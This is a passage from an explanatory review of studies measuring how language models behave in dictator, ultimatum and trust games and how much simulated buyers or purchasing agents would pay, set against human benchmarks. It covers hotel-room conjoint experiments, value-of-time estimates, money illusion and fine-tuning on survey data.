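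The results of some of these games depended as much on arithmetic as on generosity. Ma asked the models to calculate what both players would end up with and discarded every game in which they got it wrong. That left 96 percent of the games for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 5 percent, or 535 games, for the smallest Qwen. A gift is weak evidence of how a model weighs the two players' interests if the model can't work out how much each player ends up with.

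### The same model in different roles

A model's choices can be generous in one role and undemanding or stingy in another. GPT-4 always offered half when it was dividing the money. When it was the responder in Mei and colleagues' ultimatum game and had to state the lowest offer it would accept, its most common answer was $1 out of $100, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept, though it also often answered $50.

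Role also matters in the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared three language models with people. In a single round, both the models and the people sent about half of their points, but the models returned more as receivers, at 23 to 32 percent compared with 17 percent for people.

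Comparing offers in the dictator and ultimatum games is another way to study why a player gives. A player who wants to be fair, or who fears rejection, has no reason to offer less in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Yet five of the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' study offered less there. The researchers conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the two games. The instructions may be partly responsible, because only the ultimatum version includes an argument that a sensible responder would accept any offer. A model that relied on this argument would treat a low offer as safe.

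GPT-3.5 also made this mistake when giving advice, but mostly avoided it when playing. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024) found that the model suggested an average of 6.44 in the dictator game and 4.13 in the ultimatum game.

### Personas and framing

Charities might want to use simulated donors to find out whom to ask and how. For that purpose, the average gift matters less than whether simulated gifts vary with the donor and the situation as real ones do.

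In every game, Ma gave the model a randomly generated persona with an age, sex, education, income, occupation and personality type. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the persona would meet afterwards. The dictator could only give money in half of the designs, and could also take it in the others. For example, if both players start with $100 and the dictator receives another $100, taking $20 leaves the dictator with $220 and the other player with $80. People tend to give less when taking is possible.

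Ma then tested whether each of 14 factors moved the gifts in the direction that human studies had found. Two of them, household income and the model's temperature setting, have no established human direction, so a model could match people on at most 12. The largest Llama model matched them on ten. GPT-4o matched them on two, giving more to strangers whom the persona would meet and less when it could also take money. Neither friendship nor any personal characteristic had a significant effect on GPT-4o's gifts, so its answers would not have helped a charity decide which donors to approach.

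About 9,600 of GPT-4o's games passed the arithmetic check, so small samples don't explain this result. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes from models may also remove real differences between groups. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Matching the direction of an effect is a lenient standard, because a model can get the direction right and still give far too much or too little.

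In a second set of games, Ma told the models to predict what a person with a given profile would do instead of acting as that person, but their answers still did not consistently match people's behavior. GPT-4o matched people on four factors, and the largest Llama model again matched them on ten. Ma also cites a benchmark by Capraro and colleagues in which GPT-4o overestimated people's altruism when predicting dictator games.

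The models had to explain each gift, and Ma counted words that psychologists associate with compassion and empathy. These words did not consistently appear with larger gifts. A warm explanation is therefore poor evidence of what produced the amount, and Ma notes that models may write such explanations after choosing the amount.

Models also respond to social cues that have little to do with the recipient's needs. In Mei and colleagues' dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave more when the prompt said a host was watching or asked for an explanation. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 usually set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 when told to answer as a mathematician and at $50 when told to answer as a legislator. People also tend to be more generous when someone is watching, so some of these shifts are realistic.

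One shift in Polachek and colleagues' study is harder to defend because it came from repeating an instruction. The ultimatum prompt began by telling models to respond as a human would, and repeating this at the end raised the offers of seven of the ten models. GPT-4o already offered far more than the villagers, and the repetition widened the gap.

### Stakes and money that exists only in the prompt

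In the Indian experiment, the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, most of a year's work, and the smallest less than two hours. The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Polachek and colleagues gave the models the same four sums and added a fifth, 200,000 rupees. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. The shares other models offered rose and fell without a clear pattern or stayed about the same. The researchers also fitted a trend line to each model's offers, and most of the lines sloped downwards, but less steeply than the one for people.

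The human pattern is itself uncertain. Larney and colleagues, cited by Polachek and colleagues, warn that the Indian sample was fairly small and may not be representative. Still, the villagers had a reason to treat 20,000 rupees differently from 20, since the larger sum could substantially affect their finances for the year, whereas a model's two prompts differ only in the amount stated.

According to the prompts, the model will receive its earnings "in cash, in private", which can't happen. Mei and colleagues had no way to pay the models, so they asked them how they would behave instead. A direct test for hypothetical bias in a model would compare the amounts given in response to two prompts that differ only in whether the gift is imaginary or real. Neither study made this comparison.

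In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered half of the money when asked a hypothetical question in one study and 23 percent when promised cash in the other. This difference resembles hypothetical bias in people, but the prompt that promised cash also urged the proposer to offer as little as possible, which alone could explain the lower offer. GPT-4's identical dictator gifts in Mei and colleagues' study resemble people's gifts in the £1 dictator games described earlier, where gifts bunched more closely around half when the money was imaginary.

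Even a good test of this kind would show only how a model responds to a claim about money. The gift would be real only if the researcher made the payment and the model had some reason to expect it. The researcher, not the model, would still be the one paying.

These games also differ from a charity appeal because the recipient is an anonymous participant or a friend, with no stated need or cause. Slama and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, used real causes but measured which recipients a model favoured, not how much it would give. A model that splits $100 equally with a stranger might give all or none of it to a malaria charity.

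Before the ultimatum game, some villagers had earned between 37 and 1,280 rupees in another task, 493 on average. These earnings did not significantly change their offers. Polachek and colleagues reproduced this condition by adding a sentence that told the model it had either 493 or 0 rupees in wealth. Nine of the ten models offered less when told they had 493 rupees. The reduction was substantial for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5, and very small for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5.

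The villagers' situation differs from the one described in the prompts. A villager who has earned 493 rupees remembers the work and knows what the money could buy. She may feel both that she deserves it and that she can now afford to be kind. The prompt gives only the amount, with no memory of work and no bills to pay. The comparison group differs too. Villagers without the earlier task still had their homes, savings and families' incomes, while the corresponding prompt describes someone with no wealth. Oddly, most models offered more as this penniless person than as the slightly richer one. The number may have acted as a cue about what kind of exercise this was.

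Moreover, only the earlier wealth was earned. The sum the players divided was a windfall for both the villagers and the models. Most household donations come out of wages, so a study of them would have to make the donated money itself feel earned. A prompt can state that the persona worked for the money, and a model may then give less, but this would show only what the model associates with earned money.

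### Pay-what-you-want tickets

Some voluntary payments are partly gifts and partly purchases. Under pay-what-you-want pricing, for example, a museum or concert hall lets visitors choose how much to pay above the minimum. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of pricing to compare models with 522 Koreans in their thirties.

The participants had answered 65 questions on topics including their income, education, cultural tastes and sense of moral obligation. They then read about two hypothetical events, an art exhibition and a music performance. For each event, they said whether they would go at the regular price, whether they would go if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. Their answers are therefore stated preferences.

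Choi and colleagues gave each participant's 65 answers to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, told the model to answer as that person, and asked the same questions in Korean. Each model got all of a person's answers right for fewer than 5 percent of participants. This standard is harsh, because a model fails if it names 10,000 won for someone who would pay 12,000. The individual results are more informative. Among people who would go to the concert if they could choose the price, GPT-4o named the exact amount for 5 percent, Qwen for 10 percent and Llama for 22 percent. People's amounts varied widely, while the models' amounts clustered at a few prices.

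In another condition, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the person's real ones before asking the next question. Exact matches for the concert rose to 16 percent for GPT-4o and 34 percent for Qwen, so part of the original error had come from the models building on their own wrong answers. Qwen's amounts, however, clustered even more. Rewriting the 65 answers as a life story did not help, and telling the model to reason step by step did not consistently help.

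The models predicted group patterns somewhat better, such as whether people with more education would pay more. Choi and colleagues ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated answers and counted how often a characteristic changed payments in the same direction in both. The directions matched 55 to 66 percent of the time when the models relied on their own earlier replies and 72 to 86 percent when they saw people's real earlier replies, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

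The models' yes-or-no answers differed widely in generosity, even though the personas and questions were identical. Of the 522 participants, 409 would go to the concert if they could choose the price. Llama answered yes for 521 participants, Qwen for 453 and GPT-4o for 254. Llama was correct for 79 percent of participants, but always answering yes would have been correct for 78 percent. GPT-4o was correct for 57 percent.

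Since visitors could name a very low price, the 113 people who declined probably had reasons other than money, such as a lack of time or interest in the music. Llama's answers included almost none of these refusals. A concert hall that planned its seating with Llama would have expected 27 percent more visitors than the participants' own answers implied, and 38 percent fewer with GPT-4o.

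## Prices inferred from a model's own choices

The models in the concert study named their own amounts, but researchers can also infer willingness to pay (WTP) from a model's choices. In a conjoint study, the model chooses between products that differ in features and price, and researchers calculate how large a price difference would offset each feature. When the model is acting as a purchasing agent rather than a simulated customer, the result shows how much more of its user's money it would spend to get each feature.

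### How choices become a price

The calculation starts from the same kind of formula that Buchanan and Foster used, utility plus random noise, which economists call a random utility model. The researcher now writes the utility as a weighted sum of the product's features. For a hotel room, the formula might be

*U* = *a* × view + *b* × club + *c* × price + *ε*.

Here "view" is 1 for a harbour view and 0 for a city view, and "club" is 1 if the guest may use the hotel's club and 0 if not. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights of the three features, and *c* is normally negative because a higher price makes a room less appealing. The last term, *ε*, covers everything else that affected the choice.

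Since the researcher can't observe *ε*, she can calculate only the probability that one room has a higher *U* than the other. If *V* is *U* without *ε*, and *ε* follows a particular bell-like curve, the probability of choosing room A over room B is

*P*(A) = exp(*V*(A)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))].

This is the multinomial logit model. It has the same form as the temperature formula, with more terms in the denominator when there are more options. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

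To find the WTP for club access, imagine two rooms that are identical except that one has club access and costs *d* dollars more. They are equally appealing when

*b* + *c* × *d* = 0, so *d* = −*b* / *c*.

WTP is the feature's coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. If club access adds 2 to a room's appeal and each dollar of price lowers it by 0.01, club access is worth $200.

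The size of a coefficient depends on both what the model favours and how consistently it chooses. Doubling every coefficient makes the choices more predictable but does not change the WTP, −*b* / *c*, so two models can have the same WTP even if one chooses far more erratically.

At a temperature of zero, the model's draws aren't random, so *ε* stands for whatever the formula misses, such as a feature that has a larger effect on the choice when combined with another. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) fits the same logit to the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of to its picks. This keeps information that a single pick discards, because the pick is the same whether the model gave that option a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent.

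### 240 choices between hotel rooms

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method on models acting as travel assistants. They varied seven features of a Hong Kong hotel room, including the price, which took five values from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. This produced 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 dilemmas. They told the models that the user relied on the assistant for all decisions, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They report results for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at a temperature of zero.

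Before fitting the logit, they standardised the features, which means that each coefficient shows the effect of a change of one standard deviation. To get back to Hong Kong dollars, one divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature. This is 565.7 for price and 0.5 for club access, which half of the rooms had. Gemini's coefficients were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price, so

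WTP = (9.94 × 565.7) / (13.25 × 0.5) ≈ HK$849,

or about US$110. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the reported values are positive.) Leaving aside Gemini's leaning towards option A, these coefficients imply that it would pick the room with club access about 76 percent of the time if it cost HK$800 more, and almost never if it cost HK$1,200 more.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
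|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Each floor higher | HK$8 | HK$11 | HK$11 | HK$22 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | HK$325 | HK$304 | HK$165 | HK$226 |
| Smartphone | HK$1,287 | HK$377 | HK$128 | HK$164 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

The values inferred from all three models' choices were lower than the guests' for the view and higher floors, and much higher for club access and free cancellation. The result for floors is weak because the coefficients for Llama and GPT-4o were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Swapping options A and B changed some values considerably. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's value for free cancellation fell from HK$1,616 to HK$1,234. The features explained Gemini's choices best. The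 logit's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features explain nothing and 1 if they explain every choice, was 0.92 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama.

The guests' figures come from a 2015 study by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues. According to Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, they interviewed 808 guests of a single luxury hotel in downtown Hong Kong, each of whom made six choices between hypothetical rooms. These guests had already chosen an expensive hotel, paying HK$2,434 a night on average, and more than half had booked a harbour view. Their answers were also stated preferences. Reusens and colleagues therefore use the figures as a reference for size and direction, not as a standard of correctness. An agent that matched them exactly could still serve a user badly if she planned to spend the evening out and didn't care about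 the view.

Revenue Hub also gives the hotel's own charges, which Reusens and colleagues did not compare with the models' values. The hotel charged HK$400 more for a harbour view, HK$980 for club access and HK$960 for free cancellation. Of the nine values inferred from the three models' choices, all but Gemini's value for free cancellation are closer to the hotel's charge than to the guests' valuation. This is consistent with the suspicion that models reproduce list prices from their training text, but three features of one hotel can't establish it. The hotel's club package also included facilities that the hypothetical rooms did not.

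### Descriptions, past bookings and personas

Club access had the longest description in the prompt, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut these details, the value of club access fell by about half for all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

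Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. But the experiment doesn't separate style from content. Breakfast is worth money, and a guest who no longer knows that the club serves it should pay less for access. The mention of boats and sunsets is a better example of persuasion, although even that includes some information about the view.

Travel assistants usually have some information about their users, so in further tests the prompt included the user's past choices, a short persona, or both. The table gives the resulting values for club access.

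| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Chose the more expensive room three times | about HK$12,000 | about HK$11,500 | about HK$8,500 |
| Business traveller, company pays | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$92,562 |
| Student on a tight budget | −HK$190 | HK$160 | No estimate |
| Student who chose the cheaper room three times | HK$181 | HK$243 | No estimate |

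The guests in the human study differed much less. Business travellers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411.

The business figures look less absurd given the prompt, in which the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Someone who gives up no money for a better room has no WTP in the usual sense, and an assistant that ignored the price would be following its instructions. The human business travellers presumably had expense limits or a manager who checked the bill.

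Past choices are harder to interpret. A user who booked the more expensive room three times may have a taste for luxury, or that room may simply have suited them better each time. The models responded as if the three bookings were strong evidence of indifference to price. A single example could even have the opposite of the intended effect. After one clear case of the user choosing the cheaper room, GPT-4o's values rose for every feature except the minibar.

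Directly instructing a model to prioritise price also has a large effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fitted a similar logit to the choices of shopping agents that saw screenshots of a mock store. With the instruction, the coefficient on the logarithm of price went from about −1.8 to −5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and to −9.2 for GPT-4.1. If the other coefficients had stayed the same, the WTP for every other feature would have fallen to about a third for Claude and a fifth for GPT-4.1.

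### Twenty-eight booking agents

Three models are too few to show how much agents differ. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight companies on choices between 179 real New York hotels, with prices and some other details redrawn for each choice. Every choice appeared twice, the second time with the hotels in reverse order. Kireyev reported the results as WTP for one extra point on a ten-point guest review score, at a nightly rate of $250.

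Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, inferred prices ranged from $68 for Google's small Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. They also varied widely within the same model family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether a model favoured low prices or high quality. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A company that switched to a cheaper model to save on computing could therefore pay more for hotels.

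Kireyev also collected human estimates from published research, which put the value of a review point at no more than about $61. The choices of all 20 models implied a higher value. The human studies measured different things, such as how room rates rise with reviews, and nobody has given people the same choices as the models, so the gap is only a rough indication that models overspend on quality.

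The dollar amounts also depend on how the model answers and what it is told. When Phi-4 Mini reasoned in writing before choosing, the inferred value of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. Telling six of the models to book for a value-conscious client raised the amount for all six, perhaps because "value" can mean quality as much as economy. The ranking of the models changed less than the amounts.

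### When an estimate means nothing

Researchers can fit a logit to almost any set of choices, so an estimate can look precise even when the language model was not weighing features against price at all.

**Always choosing the first option.** Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested picked the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. All five were small and openly available, including Llama 3.1 8B. Reusens and colleagues saw the same pattern in the small models they tested and excluded those models from their results. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the pattern, but averaging over the two orders hides it, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each product exactly half the time and appear indifferent. Researchers therefore have to check how often a model picks each position before they interpret its choices.

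When Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini the business persona and three past choices of expensive rooms, the price coefficient *c* was positive. Gemini favoured higher prices in themselves, apparently treating price as a sign of comfort. This makes −*b* / *c* negative for every desirable feature, as if the user would have to be compensated for a better view. The formula only works if the chooser would rather pay less, so the negative number should not be read as a low valuation.

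Negative values can also arise when the price coefficient has the right sign. With the student persona, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95 percent of dilemmas. This left few choices for estimating the value of other features, and several of those estimates were slightly negative.

Dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives a huge WTP, and a small error in the coefficient can change the WTP's sign. When Kireyev presented the hotels as structured data, Phi-4 Mini's price coefficient was +0.03 with a standard error of 0.14, so he reported no WTP for it. Carson (2019) points out that this is a general weakness of the method, because the true price coefficient might always be arbitrarily close to zero. The standard error of the ratio is therefore, strictly speaking, undefined.

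**Choices decided by price alone.** When playing the student, Gemini always chose the cheapest room. A more negative price coefficient therefore always fits the data better, so there is no best-fitting value. The choices still show that none of the extras on offer was worth even HK$400, the smallest price difference in the dilemmas.

The largest possible price difference between two rooms was HK$1,600, so Llama's HK$1,874 for club access is extrapolated beyond any choice the model faced. Gemini's HK$92,562 is 29 times the price of the most expensive room. These figures indicate that price had little effect on the models' choices, but the data don't support the amounts themselves.

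The logit also assumes that every feature trades against price at a constant rate. Some agents may instead apply rules in order, such as choosing the better-rated product and comparing prices only if the ratings are equal. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found signs of this in shopping agents, which became much more sensitive to price when the products' ratings were equal. For such an agent, a single dollar value for a rating point averages over choices with equal ratings and choices with unequal ratings, where price matters much less.

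Looking for the point of indifference directly avoids some of these assumptions. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added a sales claim to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the headphones with the claim, whether it described them as a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers or as nearly out of stock. This preference disappeared when the headphones cost 12.9 percent more with the best-seller claim, but only 1.6 percent more with the scarcity claim.

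With this method, Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred the supposed best-seller at more than twice the price, so the test found no price at which the model switched to the alternative. Buecheler and colleagues do not call their result WTP, because that would require a specified user with a budget and a reason to choose truthfully.

### The value of an hour

Transport planners use the same formula to put a price on time. The coefficient on an hour of travel divided by the coefficient on a dollar of cost is the amount, in dollars, that a traveller would pay to save an hour. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 driving routes that differed in duration, cost and whether trucks were on the road. The routes came from a 2001 study of American drivers by John Calfee and colleagues. The prompts gave the driver's wage, sex, age, education and reason for travelling.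 Yan and colleagues analysed the results with a version of the logit that treats each ranking as a series of choices: the best of the 13 routes, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on.

GPT-4o's choices implied an average value of $7.92 for an hour, within the inflation-adjusted human range of $6.02 to $10.56. They also implied a higher value of time on business trips than on leisure trips, as people's choices do. Yan and colleagues call this a high degree of similarity.

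Other results make the agreement less impressive. Drivers earning $50 an hour valued time at $8.77, only 30 percent more than drivers earning $15. The income elasticity (the percentage by which the value of time rises when income rises by 1 percent) stayed below 0.3 in every test, significantly lower than in people.

The estimates also depended heavily on the prices of the routes. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher costs and unchanged travel times, which raised the average price of saving an hour. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, their equations imply these values:

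| Average price of saving an hour on the routes offered | Implied value of an hour to the driver |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (the original routes) | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The driver is the same in every row, yet the value of her time rises more than fivefold and stays close to the going rate. Human estimates also rise with the prices on offer, which Yan and colleagues count as another similarity. But GPT-4o may therefore have matched the drivers of 2001 largely because it ranked the same routes at the same prices, and with different tolls the match would have disappeared.

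Models newer than GPT-4o differ in the value they place on time. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment, and varied only the user's country. Because the user receives the money, this measures willingness to accept rather than WTP. The average for users in European countries ranged from $6.30 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to $20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For users in African countries, it ranged from $1.10 to $16.50.

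The prices inferred from the choices of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro closely followed average national incomes. Mistral Large 3's prices did not, and under one of three wordings they were at the $25 maximum in all 193 countries. The $25 figure is another estimate at the edge of the tested range, so it shows only that the model's price was at least $25.

### Prices, inflation and currency

All these calculations assume that a dollar is a stable measure of what the chooser gives up. People sometimes judge an amount by its face value instead of by what it buys, a tendency called money illusion. Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, put questions from a well-known 1997 study to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question ten times.

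| Question | Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the best house sale, allowing for inflation or deflation? | The seller who lost 23% in dollars but gained 2% in real terms | 98% | 37% |
| What does it cost you to drink a bottle of wine bought for $20 and now worth $75? | $75 | 97% | 20% |
| All prices and incomes have risen by 25%. Are you now more or less likely to buy the armchair you wanted? | Less likely | 33% | 38% |
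| Who is happier: Ann, with a 2% raise and no inflation, or Barbara, with a 5% raise and 4% inflation? | Barbara | 53% | 64% |

Unlike most people, the models gave the textbook economics answer to the first two questions. A user may want an agent that calculates this way, but it would mislead a firm simulating its customers. On the armchair question, which is the closest to a purchase, the models showed almost as much money illusion as people did. Their answers about Ann and Barbara are harder to call a bias, because someone who knows about money illusion could reasonably predict that Barbara would be happier.

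Some replies named the 1997 study or identified the question as a test of money illusion, so the models may have done well partly because they recognised the material. Changing the currency is a less familiar test of whether the size of the numbers matters. Reusens and colleagues repeated their hotel dilemmas in US dollars, so a HK$1,600 room cost about $208. Most values stayed similar after conversion, but GPT-4o's value for club access rose above Llama's, and in one run Llama's choices favoured lower floors.

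## How closely simulated buyers match people's average willingness to pay

A purchasing agent that values club access more than most hotel guests do may still be doing what its user wants. A model that answers as a customer must meet a stricter standard, because a firm can only use its answers if they resemble those of real customers. The simplest test is to compare the average amount simulated customers would pay for a product or feature with the average amount people would pay.

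### About 300 people and GPT-3.5

Brand and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons. In April 2024 they ran five conjoint studies (two on toothpaste, two on laptops and one on tablets), each with about 300 US adults. Every participant made 12 choices, each time picking the better of two products and then saying whether they would buy it or leave the shop with nothing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models, answered nearly the same questions. The prompt told the model that it was a customer in a shop whom an interviewer had picked at random. It then described two products and reminded the model that it could choose not to buy either. Brand and colleagues showed the model every possible pair, since fatigue wasn't a concern. In the first laptop study, they collected 150 answers for each of 5,778 pairs, for about $100. The human participants in that study gave about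 3,600 answers. They fitted a logit model to both sets of choices to estimate willingness to pay (WTP).

Collecting many answers makes an estimate repeatable but not necessarily valid. In the second laptop study, which added a built-in projector, about 3.5 million answers from GPT-3.5 implied that the projector was worth $1,074, and a random 1 percent of those answers implied $1,075. People valued the projector at about a third of that.

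### The value of fluoride

A pilot study in March 2023 had looked very promising. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, was asked to choose between Colgate and Crest toothpastes with and without fluoride, and its choices implied that fluoride was worth $3.40. In a 2020 survey of 401 people, Fong and colleagues had arrived at $3.27, and their estimates also matched actual market shares. The model's training data ended too early to include their results, so it can't have repeated them.

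The pilot's other estimate was further from the human one. The model's estimated willingness to pay for a deodorant without aluminium was $0.91, compared with $1.97 for the people in Fong and colleagues' survey. Brand and colleagues describe both estimates as within 50 percent of the human ones, but $0.91 is 54 percent too low.

The close match for fluoride disappeared when the researchers changed the model and the survey.

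| Model and survey | Implied value of fluoride |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, pilot survey | $3.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, same survey | $4.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, same survey without the customer's income | $4.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first main study, with flavours added | $8.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, second main study, with unusual flavours as well | $9.30 |

People's answers changed much less. Participants in the two main studies valued fluoride at $2.60 and $2.90, not far from the 2020 figure of $3.27. Brand and colleagues think that adding flavours and pairs of toothpastes from the same brand altered the model's preferences but not people's. A company that had run only the pilot would have had no reason to expect the model's preferences to change.

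Llama's HK$1,874 for club access is an extrapolation, and so are the figures in the table, because no two toothpastes differed in price by more than $2. GPT-3.5's $1,074 for the projector is also an extrapolation, because the laptops' prices differed by at most $400.

The way of asking also affected the result. When Brand and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 directly how much more it would pay for fluoride, the average answer was $1.20. Comparing how demand fell with price for toothpaste with and without fluoride gave $1.19. They judged these two methods inferior and used conjoint studies for the rest of their work. The conjoint estimate was the closest of the three to the human figure for fluoride but the furthest from it for aluminium, where the direct question gave $1.30 and the demand curves gave $1.26. Without the human answers, a researcher would not have known which estimate to believe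 for either product.

### Good matches and wrong signs

GPT-3.5 was most accurate on laptop memory and storage. Its values for these features were 64 to 90 percent of people's in the first laptop study, and it was about as accurate in the second, which had new participants. This level of accuracy could help a firm decide whether a feature is worth investigating.

Other estimates had the wrong sign, which is a worse mistake than a wrong amount because it can lead a firm to add something customers dislike. People preferred Apple's MacBook to Microsoft's Surface laptop, but in the second laptop study GPT-3.5's answers implied that the MacBook was worth about $103 less than the Surface. People also preferred the larger of two screens, while GPT-3.5's answers favored the smaller one. The researchers found that its answers favored 13 inches over any smaller or larger size. Since the laptops in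 the study came only in 13 and 15 inches, this looked like a general dislike of larger screens.

In the tablet study, GPT-3.5 favored the iPad in its answers, as people did, but its willingness to pay for memory, storage and screen size was 70 to 312 percent higher than theirs.

Simulated customers would be most useful to a firm for new features, because it has no sales data for them. Brand and colleagues tested two invented toothpaste flavours, pancake and cucumber. People disliked both and would have needed a discount of about $7.00 to choose pancake over mint. GPT-3.5 put a positive value on both flavours. Some of its replies gave a wish to try something new as the reason, and one rejected both toothpastes on offer because neither had a new flavour. The model had correctly predicted that people would dislike cinnamon and strawberry, which are existing toothpaste flavours, so its accuracy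 on familiar features was a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

The participants who served as the human benchmark were younger, better educated and more often Democrats than the US population, and they spent no money. A difference between their answers and the model's may therefore not be an error about American shoppers in general. But pancake toothpaste would probably be unpopular with a more representative sample too.

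### Fine-tuning on earlier surveys

Many firms have old surveys on similar products. To test whether these would help, Brand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on human answers. Each training example paired a survey question with one participant's choice, so a study with 300 participants and 12 questions yields 3,600 examples.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the first toothpaste study and tested it on the second, which had the unusual flavours. They trained another on the first laptop study and tested it on laptops with projectors and on tablets.

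| Feature | GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | About three times the human value | Close to the human value |
| Cucumber flavour | Wrong sign | Right sign, within 30% of the human value |
| Pancake flavour | Wrong sign | Right sign, −$2.40 (people: about −$7.00) |
| MacBook instead of Surface | Wrong sign | Right sign |
| Larger laptop screen | Wrong sign | No better |
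| Projector in a laptop | About three times the human value | Close to the human value |
| Tablet memory and storage | Too high | Further from the human values |
| Larger tablet screen | Too high | Nearer in amount, but wrong sign |

The results for pancake, cucumber and the projector are the most useful, because the training examples didn't mention these features. Some of what the model had learned about how people choose toothpaste and laptops carried over to them. A firm that had used the fine-tuned model to screen new flavours would have correctly dropped both pancake and cucumber.

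The improvement did not extend from laptops to tablets, although the two surveys asked about the same features. One reason may be that the best tablets had 8 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, the lowest levels in the laptop survey. In the training examples, people had treated these levels as the worst on offer. Brand and colleagues also point out that the tablet estimates were the least accurate to begin with.

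Fine-tuning is therefore most helpful to a firm that has already surveyed its customers about the same kind of product. Even such a firm may be able to get a better estimate by using a newer model instead. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's estimate for the projector was about $333, which was also close to the human figure.

### Customers with different incomes

Firms often want to know how much particular groups of customers would pay. Brand and colleagues added an income bracket to the prompt, such as "less than $50,000", and compared the model's answers with those of participants in that bracket.

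GPT-3.5 exaggerated the effect of income. In the first laptop study, people who earned less than $50,000 valued a gigabyte of memory at $17.80, and people who earned more than $150,000 valued it at $19.40. The model's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60. About half of the people in each group chose to buy nothing, while the model bought nothing 95 percent of the time when given the lowest income and 34 percent of the time when given the highest. It correctly predicted that the MacBook's appeal would rise with income, but wrongly applied the same pattern to everything else.

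The researchers then fine-tuned the model on answers labelled with each participant's income and gender. The table shows the resulting values for the projector.

| Household income | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with income and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $219 | −$118 | $169 |
| $50,000–$74,999 | $424 | $143 | $169 |
| $75,000–$150,000 | $430 | $637 | $174 |
| Over $150,000 | $142 | $2,787 | $192 |

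Fine-tuning removed the absurd values but also nearly all the differences between groups, including the difference between men and women. Men valued the MacBook at $50 less than the Surface and women valued it at $249 more, but the fine-tuned model's figures were $45 and $57. Brand and colleagues suggest that a firm interested in particular groups might have to train a separate model for each.

The human value for the highest bracket in the table comes from only about 33 people, so the drop from $430 to $142 may be partly chance. GPT-3.5's $2,787 for that bracket should not be read as a WTP because its price coefficient was positive, as Gemini's was for one business traveller in the hotel study.

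### From "realistic" to "often inaccurate"

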